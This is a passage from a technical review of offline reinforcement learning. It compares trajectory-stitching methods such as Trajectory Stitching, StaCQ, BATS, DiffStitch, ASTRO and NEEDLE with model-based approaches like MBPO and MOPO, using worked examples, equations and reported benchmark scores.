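In Case B, V is 0 at m and 10 at m′, so the values favour replacing m with m′ as the successor of s0. But the log contains only one transition from s0, and it goes to m, so a network that fits the log well puts the peak of its distribution at m. Because m′ cannot be more likely than m under this distribution, it fails the plausibility check, and the method leaves Log 1 unchanged.

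More data can change the outcome. Suppose m is at 0 and m′ is at 1 on a line, and four trajectories leave from states so close to s0 that the networks treat them as the same. If three go to 1 and one goes to 0, the predicted average is 0.75, which is closer to m′, so m′ is likelier than m. If the networks agree, the autoencoder generates an action from s0 to m′. The new trajectory runs from s0 to m′ to g and replaces Log 1, because its predicted total is 10 and Log 1's is 0. A policy cloned from the new log then takes the best path. If one trajectory had gone to 1 and three to 0, the average would have been 0.25 and the check would have failed.

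This follows from what p(s′ | s) measures. Hepburn and Montana call it the environment's forward dynamics, but it also depends on who was acting:

p(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over actions and π is the behaviour policy. In a deterministic environment where a different action leads to each next state, p(s′ | s) is simply how often the behaviour policy took the action that leads to s′. An action it never took has probability zero. If the networks were exact, then, the method could never add an unlogged action at all. Its new links exist because the networks blur similar states together, and they mostly replace an unusual bad move with a more common good one. A move that is rare and excellent does not qualify, although implicit Q-learning can at least give it extra weight.

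The bell shape causes a separate problem. Suppose a robot passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. The average of the two next states lies directly behind the pillar. If some other trajectory visited that spot, all five networks may assign it a higher likelihood than either state the robot really moved to, even though no single step leads there. The ensemble cannot detect this error because every network predicts a distribution with a single peak.

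### Results on D4RL

The table gives the normalised scores that Hepburn and Montana report on the D4RL locomotion logs. Each stitching score is an average over 15 policies, five cloned from each of three stitched logs.

| Log | Cloning | Stitching, then cloning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 55.3 | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.9 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 75.6 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
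| Hopper medium-expert | 62.3 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 60.7 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.2 | 108.8 | 109.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 29.6 | 50.2 | 94.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 38.5 | 39.8 | 44.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 34.7 | 61.5 | 73.9 |

Stitching raised the score on all nine logs. The improvement was large on logs that mix good and bad behaviour and small on the medium logs, which come from a single policy and contain few alternative successors. Stitching changed almost nothing on the logs from a pure expert. Results on the medium-replay logs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 17.2 on Hopper's. In *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter workshop version of the work, Hepburn and Montana (2022) concede that the medium-replay logs seem better suited to methods based on dynamic programming,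 which learn values by repeated updates.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from joining trajectories, because the method also discards poor trajectories and copies good segments many times, and either could improve a cloned policy without any new actions. Hepburn and Montana tested one alternative explanation by cloning the original log with each step weighted by the value of its state. This scored 66.0 on Hopper medium-expert, far below the 94.8 from stitching, and 59.2 on Hopper medium, against 64.3. But weighting by value is a mild form of selection. Over the nine logs, cloning totals 507.8 and stitching followed by cloning totals 628.3. Cloning only the best tenth of the trajectories totals 666.2 without any new actions, in the comparison that Kostrikov and colleagues published. The locomotion logs therefore give only weak support to the claim that the new links cause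 the improvement.

The workshop version also reports the best of several checkpoints from each training run. Picking the best one requires running the policies in the simulator, which offline learning does not allow, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

In another experiment Hepburn and Montana controlled how much expert data a log contained. They trained an expert for Hopper and one for Walker2d, recorded each with random noise added to its actions, and mixed in clean expert trajectories to make up between 0 and 40 per cent of the log. At all eight levels, on both robots, cloning achieved higher returns after stitching than before. The stitched policies also behaved more like the expert, except on Walker2d with no expert data. Stitching worked particularly well once the log held at least 2.5 per cent expert trajectories for Hopper and 0.1 per cent for Walker2d, which makes sense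 if the method needs a few good states to link to. For Walker2d they accepted a new trajectory only if it contained fewer than ten changes, apparently to avoid trajectories made mostly of generated actions.

A stitched log can also help train other algorithms. Hepburn and Montana trained TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that adds a cloning term to its policy training, on the original log first and switched to the stitched one for the last part of the run. Its score rose from 98.0 to 109.1 on Hopper medium-expert and from 60.9 to 77.4 on Hopper medium-replay. They started with the original log because the stitched one lacks the low-quality data, without which the Q-values would be inaccurate.

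### How far a single step can be trusted

The workshop version makes the strongest claim for single steps. BATS, a related method, allows links several steps long and has to lower the rewards along them because model errors can build up. Hepburn and Montana argue that their own models need no such penalty because they use them only for single steps between logged states.

Limiting links to one step removes compounding error. But the autoencoder learned from pairs of states that followed each other in the log, and for a new link it must generalise to two logged states that never did. If a wall stands between s0 and m′, no transition through it exists, and Trajectory Stitching does not predict where the generated action would lead.

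The reward network needs the same kind of test, and it does well on the part that Hepburn and Montana could measure. They trained several designs on the Hopper medium log and tried them on three other Hopper logs. A plain network did worst on the random log, where its average squared error was 0.011. A typical reward on the medium log is about 3. A network that predicts a Gaussian distribution had an error of 5.18 on the random log. However, these checks use transitions that really happened, and Trajectory Stitching may create links that cannot happen.

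### State-constrained learning

Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2025), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop the comparison with what the behaviour policy usually did. They define a state s′ as reachable from s if some action a leads there with certainty:

p(s′ | s, a) = 1 for some a.

To stay close to the data, batch-constrained methods allow only state-action pairs from the log, while state-constrained methods allow any action that leads from one logged state to another, no matter how often anyone took that action.

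To learn values in this setting they attach Q to a pair of states, so that Q(s, s′) is the return from moving to s′ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Leaving out the learning rate, the update is

Q(s, s′) ← r(s, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, s″),

where the maximum runs over all logged states s″ reachable from s′. In Case B, Q(m′, g) is 10, so Q(s0, m′) is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving to m is worth 0. The agent picks m′, and neither a smoother model nor a larger log is necessary, provided it knows that m′ is reachable.

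Given that knowledge, the state-constrained learner in a deterministic environment has all the options of the batch-constrained one and possibly more, because every next state in the log is reachable. Hepburn and colleagues prove that its policy is therefore never worse than the batch-constrained policy at any logged state. They also argue that it needs less data. With 100 states and four actions, the batch-constrained learner needs every state-action pair, or at least 400 transitions, to guarantee the best possible policy everywhere, while the state-constrained learner only needs to see each of the 100 states.

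They illustrate this in a 10-by-10 maze with four logged trajectories that cover 57 cells. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal gives 10. Batch-constrained learning reaches the goal from 11 of the 57 cells, no more than behavioural cloning. State-constrained learning reaches it from all 57. The example makes the task easier in one respect, because the learner starts with the information that neighbouring cells are reachable from each other.

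### Learning what is reachable

A robot comes with no such list of neighbours, so StaCQ, the neural-network version, estimates reachability with two models. An inverse dynamics model I proposes an action from s to ŝ′, and a forward dynamics model f predicts where that action leads. StaCQ counts ŝ′ as reachable if the prediction lands close enough:

‖f(s, I(s, ŝ′)) − ŝ′‖ ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1, the error in every coordinate of the state must stay within a tenth of the range that random actions from s could cover. The check adds a prediction of where the new action leads, which Trajectory Stitching lacks. But it only tests whether two models agree, and both learned from the same log. In the pillar example, the inverse model may average the actions for left and right into one that goes straight ahead, and the forward model may average the two outcomes into the spot behind the pillar, so that they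 agree on a step through the pillar.

StaCQ next trains a Q-network on the recorded and new links, and trains a policy to reach states with high Q while staying close to the best reachable logged state. This is looser than the theory, because the policy's predicted next state need not be in the log and the training targets use Q-values at such predicted states. Hepburn and colleagues add random noise to the policy's actions during training to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the forward model.

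On the nine D4RL locomotion logs, StaCQ totals 813.0, well above implicit Q-learning and Trajectory Stitching. Part of the lead comes from adjusting settings for each robot. With one setting for all nine logs, StaCQ totals 770.7, still about 78 points above implicit Q-learning. On the six AntMaze logs, it totals 319.8 against 378.0 for implicit Q-learning, and it scores about 47 on both medium mazes, with a standard deviation of 27. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that implicit Q-learning's method of extracting a policy works better when rewards are rare. Errors in judging reachability should also do the most harm in mazes, because of the walls.

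The most informative test varies ε. The scores below are for two Walker2d logs.

| Threshold ε | Medium | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82.6 | 115.7 |
| 0.05 | 92.6 | 114.2 |
| 0.1 | 92.2 | 116.2 |
| 0.5 | 91.4 | 6.7 |

At ε = 0.01 on the medium log, StaCQ found no reachable states other than the recorded next state, and it scored about the same as TD3+BC. Allowing new links raised the score by about ten points. This is better evidence that links help than the D4RL totals, because the algorithm and log stay the same and only the links differ. On the medium-expert log, a tight threshold did as well as a moderate one, so extra links seem to have contributed little there. At ε = 0.5, StaCQ treated many unreachable states as reachable, so its score fell from 116 to 7. The theorem that the policy is never worse holds only if the linked states are actually reachable.

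The row for 0.01 also shows how rare Case B is for a real robot. Under a strict test, the medium log contained no pair of unconnected states that a single action would join. The useful links all depend on some tolerance, meaning the agent arrives near the intended state but not exactly at it. Fonteneau and colleagues subtract an amount from the return for each such gap, while StaCQ makes no deduction and relies on nearby states having similar values.

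### Luck and control

Both methods treat the next state as something the agent can choose, which it cannot do in a random environment. Suppose a state u offers only one action, which leads to a good state b with probability 0.6 and to a bad state w otherwise. The agent earns 10 from b and nothing from w, so u is worth 6, ignoring the discount. From another state, v, the agent always earns 8.

In the logged steps from u to w, Trajectory Stitching replaces w with b, because b is more likely and has a higher value. The autoencoder generates the only available action, and the predicted total rises from 0 to 10. After one round, every logged trajectory that passes through u appears to reach b, and the retrained value of u is 10. In the next round, the method reroutes trajectories from v to u wherever u is the more likely successor, and the cloned policy gets an average of 6 instead of a guaranteed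 8.

Values on pairs of states have the same flaw, because the maximum over s″ picks the lucky outcome. Since Q(u, b) is 10, moving to u looks worth 10. Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem by averaging over each action's outcomes before comparing actions. The D4RL locomotion scores cannot reveal this weakness, because the simulated robots follow deterministic physics.

Hepburn and colleagues' proofs assume a deterministic environment, as do those for the batch-constrained learning they compare against. They defend this assumption on the grounds that many applications, such as robot control and industrial systems, have transitions that a model can predict accurately. For random environments, they propose a wider definition, in which s′ is reachable from s if it is the most likely result of some action.

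The proposal excludes rare lucky outcomes but not common ones. In the example, b is the most likely result of the action at u, so it counts as reachable and u is still valued at 10. If the action reached b only three times in ten, b would not count as reachable, and u would be valued at 0 when its true value is 3. Any rule that sorts next states into reachable and unreachable discards their probabilities, which determine the value. Hepburn and colleagues mention probabilistic models as a possible approach and expect the main obstacle to be the amount of computation.

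### Beyond one step

Neither method can solve Case C, because its route passes through unlogged states. Hepburn and colleagues sketch an extension in which a link may take k steps, as long as it ends in a logged state. They tried k = 2 in a maze whose log was too sparse for single-step links to connect every logged cell to the goal. Two-step links connected them all, passing through cells that no trajectory had visited. This experiment assumed perfect knowledge of how the maze works. With a learned model, the second action would start from a predicted state, and its error would add to the error of the first. They identify this accumulated error and the computation needed to search so many paths as the main difficulties, and leave a practical version to later work.

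## The view that short bridges should join trajectories

In Case C, m′ is three steps from m through unlogged states, so no single action joins the two trajectories. A bridge joins them with a short sequence of synthetic actions from one logged state to another, so a learned model has to be accurate for a few steps instead of a whole task. Methods that build bridges need to test both usefulness (whether a target is worth reaching) and feasibility (whether the proposed actions would reach it).

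### Planning links on a finite log

*BATS: Best Action Trajectory Stitching* (Char, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) turns the log into a finite decision problem that contains only the logged states and, in each state, only the actions recorded there. Value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update over all states until the values stop changing, then finds the best route exactly. No neural network estimates the values, so extrapolation error cannot arise. But most logged states have only one recorded action, which leaves almost no choices to make, so the algorithm adds links between states.

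To link s to s′, BATS searches for k actions that end as close as possible to s′ according to a learned dynamics model. If the predicted end point s_k is within a set tolerance, BATS adds the actions and the predicted states in between, and treats the last action as if it led exactly to s′. Each new action earns

predicted reward − c · d(s_k, s′),

where d is a distance and c a constant. The larger the gap at the landing, the less attractive the link.

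Planning for every pair of states would take too long, so BATS narrows the candidates first. It considers a link from s to s′ only if s′ has a higher value than the state the current best policy would reach from s in the same number of steps. As a first test of feasibility, it also requires a path from s to s′ made of at most K existing steps and one jump between neighbouring states. For example, if a neighbour of s reached s′ in three steps, similar actions will probably take s there too. After each round of new links, BATS runs value iteration again. Hepburn and Montana contrast this with their own method, which keeps only high-quality trajectories, while BATS adds every link it finds. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because at the end BATS clones only trajectories that follow the best policy found by value iteration.

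The neighbour rule restricts where BATS can build a bridge. If Log 2 had started close to m and taken three steps to reach m′, BATS would plan three actions from m to m′. In Case C as drawn, no logged trajectory runs alongside the gap, so BATS would never propose the three-action link.

Char and colleagues prove a guarantee for links of one action in a deterministic environment. They use a bisimulation distance, which compares states by the rewards they lead to and is never smaller than the difference between their values. If the new action from s0 in Case B lands within a distance of 2 from m′, which is worth 10, then the true landing point is worth between 8 and 12. With a discount of 0.9, the policy's value at s0 is between 7.2 and 10.8. For any number of links, solving the finite problem with the penalties subtracted gives a lower bound on the policy's true value, and solving it with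 the penalties added gives an upper bound. If the lower bound for a new policy exceeds the upper bound for an old one, the new policy must be better.

The proof assumes that cloning reproduces the policy perfectly and that each penalty covers the landing gap. Char and colleagues expect the proof to extend to longer links but do not show this. They were able to learn a useful bisimulation distance only for Mountain Car, a small problem in which a car has to get out of a valley. For the other tasks they used ordinary distance times a constant, and the bounds do not apply there.

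Results on Mountain Car show why bridges might be more reliable than long rollouts. The log consisted mostly of random actions, with five expert trajectories. Cloning failed on this log, but BATS followed by cloning solved the task. Char and colleagues also replayed the actions of one stitched trajectory in the real environment, and the car closely followed the planned path. When they fed the same actions to the learned model and ran it on its own predictions, those predictions were badly wrong before step 100.

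The larger experiments used D4RL's two-dimensional mazes. BATS scored 141.8, 133.6 and 107.7 on the small, medium and large mazes, where the best competing methods scored 88.2, 74.8 and 150.3. The data came from a controller that wandered at random, so it contained few or no examples of standing still at the goal, and most competing policies reached the goal and then left it. BATS gained by discarding irrelevant data and planning how to stay at the goal, so its lead on the small and medium mazes cannot be credited to joining trajectories alone. Char and colleagues also limited links to a single action in all three mazes. These scores are evidence about Case B, and they concede that stitching is hard on tasks with many dimensions.

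### Generating the states in between

*DiffStitch* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) connects the end of a trajectory with a low total reward to the start of one with a high total reward. It uses no other test of whether a connection is useful, and it does not need a logged trajectory near the gap. In Case C, it would link x to t0 instead of m to m′, unless someone had cut the logs into shorter pieces beforehand.

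A generated bridge needs a suitable length, because too few steps would require impossible jumps. DiffStitch estimates the length with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into a plausible sequence of states. The model predicts the states that would usually follow the end of the poor trajectory, up to 100 steps ahead for the walking robots. DiffStitch finds the predicted state most similar to the target and uses its position as the length. If that is the twelfth state, the diffusion model fills in twelve states between the two fixed ends. An inverse dynamics model then supplies the actions, and another network supplies the rewards.

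DiffStitch measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two state vectors, which ignores their lengths. It therefore treats the states (1, 2) and (2, 4) as identical, even if the second means moving twice as fast. It also accepts the best match however poor it is. DiffStitch tests feasibility at the end, when a separate dynamics model predicts the result of every action. It discards the bridge if any prediction differs from the generated next state by more than a threshold, which Li and colleagues set between 1 and 16 depending on the dataset.

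They trained three algorithms on the enlarged logs, including Decision Transformer, which imitates logged behaviour given a total reward to aim for. The table shows average normalised scores over nine D4RL locomotion logs. The middle row comes from an earlier diffusion method that generates single transitions and does not join trajectories.

| Training data | Implicit Q-learning | TD3+BC | Decision Transformer |
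|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 79.5 | 75.4 | 73.1 |
| With separate synthetic transitions | 83.1 | 75.8 | – |
| With DiffStitch | 83.8 | 80.2 | 76.1 |

With implicit Q-learning, DiffStitch scored 4.3 points higher than the original log, but only 0.7 higher than synthetic data that did not join trajectories. Most of the gain may therefore come from more varied data. The bridges seem to matter more with TD3+BC. On Hopper, leaving out the final check made results worse in every case Li and colleagues tried, and fixing the gap at 40 steps made them worse in most cases.

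The bridges also depend heavily on the real data around them. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert dataset, all three algorithms scored about 0 when trained on the synthetic data alone, compared with more than 90 on the original data. This is surprising because, according to Li and colleagues, each synthetic trajectory also contains long stretches of logged data. They attribute the low scores to noise. Two of the three algorithms did best with four parts original data to one part synthetic.

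### When gaps are common

Bridges should help more when a log is sparse, since fewer trajectories pass close to each other. Li and colleagues found some support for this when they kept only a fifth of the Hopper medium-replay log. Adding bridges to the reduced log raised Implicit Q-learning's score from 51.0 to 67.8 and Decision Transformer's from 49.3 to 75.1.

*Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this more cleanly on simulated medical treatment by measuring direct joins and bridges separately. The method joins two patients' records directly where their states are nearly the same. Where no states are close enough, it connects the most similar pair with a Schrödinger bridge, which is roughly the most probable random path between two fixed ends. Shin, Lee and colleagues trained conservative Q-learning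 on the resulting data and report average total reward.

| Training data | 131,072 treatment records | 1,024 treatment records |
|---|---|---|
| Original log | 54.37 | 15.79 |
| With direct joins | 57.93 | 35.63 |
| With direct joins and bridges | 58.06 | 40.07 |

Bridges brought almost no improvement on the full log and 4.4 points on the small one, where direct joins still brought most of the improvement. Shin and colleagues also prove that every transition in a direct join stays close to one in the log, provided that similar patients respond similarly to the same treatment. The proof does not cover the bridges, which are the riskier part. It also assumes that a treatment has a fixed outcome. If chance plays a role, lucky outcomes can inflate the estimates, as they do in Trajectory Stitching.

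### Measuring distance in steps

Straight-line distance between states ignores walls. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, blame this for many bad bridges and choose their targets by temporal distance, the smallest number of steps from one state to another. They train a network ψ to place each state in an abstract space, where the straight-line distance

‖ψ(s) − ψ(g)‖

approximates the number of steps from s to g. To build a bridge of M steps, ASTRO picks the logged state whose distance from the starting point is nearest to M. It then samples pairs of states along the planned sequence and discards the sequence if their positions disagree too much with their learned distances. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) uses the same kind of distance to choose segments to join.

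The idea has two weak points. First, a straight-line distance is the same in both directions, but dropping off a ledge takes fewer steps than climbing back. Second, the network learns its distances from logged trajectories, using an asymmetric loss like that of implicit Q-learning. In Case C the log contains no path from m to m′, so the estimate of three steps relies on the network's generalisation, which moves part of the stitching problem into the distance function.

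ASTRO then generates the actions directly, without generating the states first. One diffusion model proposes an action sequence, and a second predicts the states those actions lead to. The first model uses the gap between the predicted and planned states to improve the actions at its next denoising step. ASTRO stores the predicted states instead of the planned ones, so the bridge matches its own dynamics model but ends near the logged target, not exactly on it.

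Yu and colleagues tested ASTRO on OGBench mazes with short logged trajectories. With implicit Q-learning, ASTRO raised success in the large ant maze from 26.2 to 51.7 per cent, while DiffStitch reached 35.0 per cent. In the giant ant maze, success stayed at 0 with every method. The table gives average success rates over four harder tasks with flow Q-learning, an algorithm whose policy can represent several different good actions in one state.

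| Variant | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Original log | 18.60 |
| ASTRO | 36.75 |
| Random targets | 24.55 |
| Targets chosen by ordinary distance | 25.85 |
| No feedback from the predicted landing | 31.80 |
| States first, actions from an inverse dynamics model | 22.20 |

Choosing targets by ordinary distance was barely better than choosing them at random. Generating the states first, as DiffStitch does, performed worse than using random targets.

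Yu and colleagues also measured how often generated steps were impossible in the large ant maze. For each step they tried random actions in the real simulator, and counted a violation if none came close to the next state. The violation rate was 17.4 per cent for states with an inverse dynamics model, 12.3 per cent for generated actions without feedback and 5.3 per cent for ASTRO. A single violation makes the whole bridge fail. If violations occurred independently, a ten-step bridge would have none about 58 per cent of the time at ASTRO's rate and 15 per cent of the time at the 17.4 per cent rate. ASTRO cannot run this check itself because the check needs the real environment.

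### Bridges between camera images

The methods above work on compact descriptions of the state, such as joint angles and positions. A robot that folds sweaters may have only camera images and its own gripper positions, and generating a believable image for every step of a bridge is hard. *Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) introduces NEEDLE, a method for such robots that generates actions but no images. It takes human demonstrations, each marked as a success or a failure, without rewards or object positions.

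NEEDLE looks for three kinds of bridge. One skips a detour within a successful demonstration. Another leaves a successful demonstration for a faster finish in a different one. The last leads from a failed attempt to a successful demonstration. For bridges between successful demonstrations, the test of usefulness counts steps:

steps saved = (steps left on the old route) − (length of the bridge + steps left from the target).

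If 200 steps remain on the old route, a 15-step bridge to a point with 120 steps left saves 65 steps. NEEDLE keeps a bridge only if it saves steps. A failed attempt has no successful route to compare with, so NEEDLE chooses the bridge that gives the shortest way to success. To limit the search, it considers only targets whose images resemble the starting image according to a pretrained vision network.

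The inverse dynamics model is a diffusion model that proposes a sequence of actions to get from a starting image to a goal image. Ren and colleagues train it on short stretches of the demonstrations, including the failed ones, because each recording contains the actions that connect any two of its images a few steps apart. The model proposes eight sequences for each pair of images.

A second network, the verifier, receives the two images and a proposed sequence, and predicts after each action whether the robot has reached the goal. If a recorded sequence reaches its goal at the ninth action, the training labels are "no" for the first eight actions and "yes" from the ninth on. The verifier is also trained on misses, which pair the same actions with a goal too far ahead or with an image from another recording. A miss shows only that those actions fail, since different actions might still connect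 the two images. Ren and colleagues set the acceptance threshold on held-out recordings, aiming at first for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A bridge can have at most 23 actions. NEEDLE cuts each accepted sequence where the verifier predicts arrival, and keeps at most one bridge per starting point.

In Case C, Log 1 counts as a failed attempt and Log 2 as a successful one. If the image at m′ resembles the one at m, the inverse dynamics model can propose three actions that lead from m to m′. The verifier only has to judge whether those actions reach m′, so it does not need to describe the two unlogged states.

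### Training on a bridge without images

The policy is trained by behavior cloning and outputs a sequence of actions for each observation. NEEDLE pairs the logged image at the start of a bridge with the bridge's actions. It also pairs earlier images with the recorded actions that lead up to the bridge, followed by the bridge's actions. These action sequences stop where the bridge ends, and the policy learns what to do next from the target demonstration's own images. The original actions stay in the data, including those that a bridge skips.

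Stopping at the end of the bridge matters because a bridge rarely reaches its target exactly. When Ren and colleagues attached the target demonstration's actions directly to the bridge, success fell from 47.2 to 42.0 per cent on one simulated task and from 53.2 to 45.6 per cent on another. Trajectory Stitching and DiffStitch both connect trajectories directly in this way, although in simpler settings.

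The robot carries out 12 actions before it looks again, so partway along a long bridge it may see a scene that no example for that bridge contains. The policy then has to generalise from similar scenes.

### Results on robots

Ren and colleagues tested NEEDLE on a real two-armed robot in two tasks: folding a sweater, and passing a plate from one hand to the other before placing it in a rack. Its success rate was 24 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method on the sweater and 18 points higher on the plate. Each policy had 50 trials per task from the same starting positions, so the gains correspond to twelve and nine additional successes. The improvement is substantial, but its exact size is uncertain. In the videos, the competing policies mostly failed by repeating a poor motion from the demonstrations, such as folding and unfolding a sleeve.

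NEEDLE was studied more closely on three simulated tasks from the Robomimic benchmark: Can and Square, in which one robot arm moves objects, and Transport, which needs two arms. Each task had 40 successful human demonstrations, half of them from the worst available group, and 150 failed attempts by earlier policies. On average, NEEDLE beat plain cloning by 8.4 points and the strongest competitor on each task by 6.9. The competitors included a version of Trajectory Stitching adapted to images.

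NEEDLE also changes how often the policy sees each recorded action, and this alone could explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues removed every example with bridge actions and kept the other changes.

| Training data | Can | Square | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 83.6 | 47.2 | 53.2 |
| Without the bridge actions | 77.2 | 42.8 | 45.6 |

The average loss is 6.1 points, so the bridges account for roughly three quarters of the gain over cloning. This is more direct evidence that joining helps than any of the D4RL comparisons, because the demonstrations and training method stay the same.

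A further test started from identical simulator states and ran either the bridge or the recorded actions for the same number of steps before a cloned policy took over. On all three tasks, the policy finished in fewer steps after the bridge than after the recorded actions. The comparison includes only cases in which both versions succeeded, so it measures the bridges' usefulness but provides little evidence about their feasibility.

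### What the verifier contributes

To test the verifier, Ren and colleagues trained policies with the same number of bridges but did not filter the proposals. Success on Transport fell from 53.2 per cent to 20.4 per cent. The policy reached 45.6 per cent with no bridge actions, so the unfiltered bridges lowered success by much more than the filtered ones had raised it. Success also fell on the other two tasks.

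The simulator measures how far the arm and the object end up from their intended positions, information NEEDLE doesn't have, and takes the larger distance. On Can, Square and Transport, about 61, 76 and 78 per cent of accepted bridges landed within 5 cm, compared with about 39, 41 and 17 per cent of rejected ones. Rejected bridges landed within 5 cm least often on Transport, which fits the damage they did there.

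Between a fifth and two fifths of accepted bridges still missed by more than 5 cm, although the target false positive rate was 1 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the verifier uses images rather than a fixed distance to classify arrival. But Ren and colleagues also calibrated it on recorded actions, whereas a bridge consists of generated actions between images that no recording connects, so the verifier's false positive rate may be higher on bridges. The policy seems to tolerate the remaining errors, perhaps because it keeps the original actions and takes a new observation after 12 steps.

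NEEDLE also does not weigh the risk of a miss against the steps saved, so once a bridge passes the threshold, it chooses a shorter route over a safer one. *Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schmähling, Burkhardt and Windisch, 2026) combines the two considerations in a theorem about positioning tasks, such as aligning a lens. It replaces a stretch of logged actions with a single move equal to their sum. The shortcut is certain to help if the gain in value is large enough compared with the total movement it replaces. The gain required depends on how much the system distorts movements and how sharply values change near the target.

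### Failed attempts and near-perfect demonstrations

Bridges from failed attempts help with unfamiliar states, because failed attempts include many states that successful demonstrations never visit. Adding these bridges to the other two kinds raised success from 41.2 to 47.2 per cent on Square and from 45.6 to 53.2 per cent on Transport. Ren and colleagues also started each policy from 50 states taken from failed attempts, excluding those in which an object had fallen out of reach. NEEDLE recovered more often than plain cloning on all three tasks, and more often than cloning weighted by an implicit Q-learning critic.

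No single kind of bridge matched the full combination on all three tasks, and how much each kind helped varied by task. On Square, bridges between different successful demonstrations reached 46.4 per cent on their own, and adding shortcuts within demonstrations lowered this to 41.2 per cent. The shortcuts may skip small corrections contained in the detours, although Ren and colleagues do not test this explanation.

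Bridges have little to improve when the demonstrations are already close to perfect. On three tasks with such demonstrations, NEEDLE scored 63.3 per cent against 62.0 for cloning at making coffee and 55.3 against 51.3 at assembling three pieces. NEEDLE and cloning both scored 46.0 at threading, where critic-weighted cloning did best with 50.0. Ren and colleagues expect difficulties with bridges that involve sustained contact, move objects far or need correction along the way, because a short fixed sequence of actions cannot react to what happens during it.

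## The view that policies should train inside a learned model

A bridge between trajectories must end at a logged state that the method chooses in advance. Training a policy inside a learned dynamics model removes both restrictions. The policy acts in the model much as it would in the real environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the resulting rollouts can find routes through states that no logged trajectory visited.

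Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *MOPO* that a good policy may have to visit states and take actions outside the log. The log often lacks the best states as well as the best actions, and the task may differ from the one the behaviour policy performed. Methods such as conservative Q-learning consider unfamiliar actions, but only in logged states. Yu, Thomas and colleagues also expect a dynamics model to generalise better than a value function, because every transition helps to train the model, even if almost all rewards are zero, and the model's targets are recorded states instead of estimates that shift during training.

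MBPO, a model-based algorithm not designed for fixed logs, averaged a score of 23.5 over twelve D4RL locomotion logs without any changes. Soft actor-critic, which trains the policy within MBPO, averaged 4.1 when it learned from the same logs without a model.

### Short rollouts from logged states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a method for online learning. MBPO trains an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts the next state and reward as a Gaussian distribution. It then picks a recorded state at random, lets the current policy act in the model for k steps from there, and adds the results to the training data. A randomly chosen network makes each prediction. Because these rollouts start from real states, they can be short even if the task is long.

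Longer rollouts show more of what the current policy would do, but they also bring more model error into training. After some algebra, Janner and colleagues' guarantee reads

true return ≥ rollout return − 2r_max · [γᵏd/(1 − γ)² + ke/(1 − γ)],

where r_max is the largest possible reward, d measures how far the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and e is the model's error on states the current policy visits. Adding a step to a k-step rollout improves the guarantee as long as γᵏd is larger than e. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the best length is 69 steps.

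Usually, however, researchers can measure the model's error only on the old policy's states. The error term in the guarantee is then e + 2d, which always exceeds γᵏd, so the guarantee is best when the model isn't used. Janner and colleagues justified using it by experiment. They found that with more training data, the model's error increased more slowly as the policy changed.

On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but fixing them at 1 step kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained worse policies than shorter rollouts did. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

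Offline, no new data corrects the model, and training pushes the policy towards states whose rewards the model overestimates.

### From model error to a penalty

MOPO therefore lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong. To find the size of this penalty, let W_j be the expected return of a policy that runs for j steps in the model and then continues in the real environment. W_0 is the true return, and W_j approaches the return in the model as j grows.

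W_j and W_{j+1} describe the same process up to the action at step j. They differ only in whether the environment or the model supplies the next state, and the real environment takes over from there in both cases. The difference between them is therefore γ^(j+1) times the average of

G(s, a) = (average V(s′) under the model) − (average V(s′) in the environment),

where V is the policy's true value function. Adding up the differences for all j gives the telescoping lemma:

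model return − true return = γ · Σ γᵗ G(s_t, a_t), averaged over rollouts in the model.

The learner can generate those rollouts but doesn't know V. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, though, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). Suppose the model's distribution over next states and the real one differ in a share D of the probability, a quantity known as the total variation distance. Then G is at most D · r_max/(1 − γ) in size. Let u(s, a) be an estimate of the model's error that is never smaller than D. MOPO trains the policy on the penalised reward

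r − λu, with λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ).

A policy's return in this penalised model never exceeds its true return. Let E(π) be the discounted sum of u along the rollouts of a policy π. The best policy in the penalised model, π̂, then satisfies

true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − 2λE(π), for every policy π.

In the proof, π̂ is the best policy in the penalised model, so its penalised return is at least that of π. The true return of π̂ is at least its penalised return. The penalised return of π is its model return minus λE(π), and its model return is at most another λE(π) below its true return.

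If π is the behaviour policy, E(π) should be small, because the model learned from that policy's data. MOPO should therefore perform about as well as the behaviour policy or better. The guarantee also covers policies that take actions or reach states outside the logged data, provided the model is accurate there.

### Why practice departs from the theory

With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, λ is 0.99/0.01 = 99. A model error of 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.99 a step, which nearly cancels the largest possible reward. An error of 0.001 at every step adds up to E(π) = 0.1, so the guarantee limits the loss to 19.8 out of a maximum return of 100. With an error of 0.01 at every step, the limit is 198, which is more than the maximum return, so the guarantee is uninformative.

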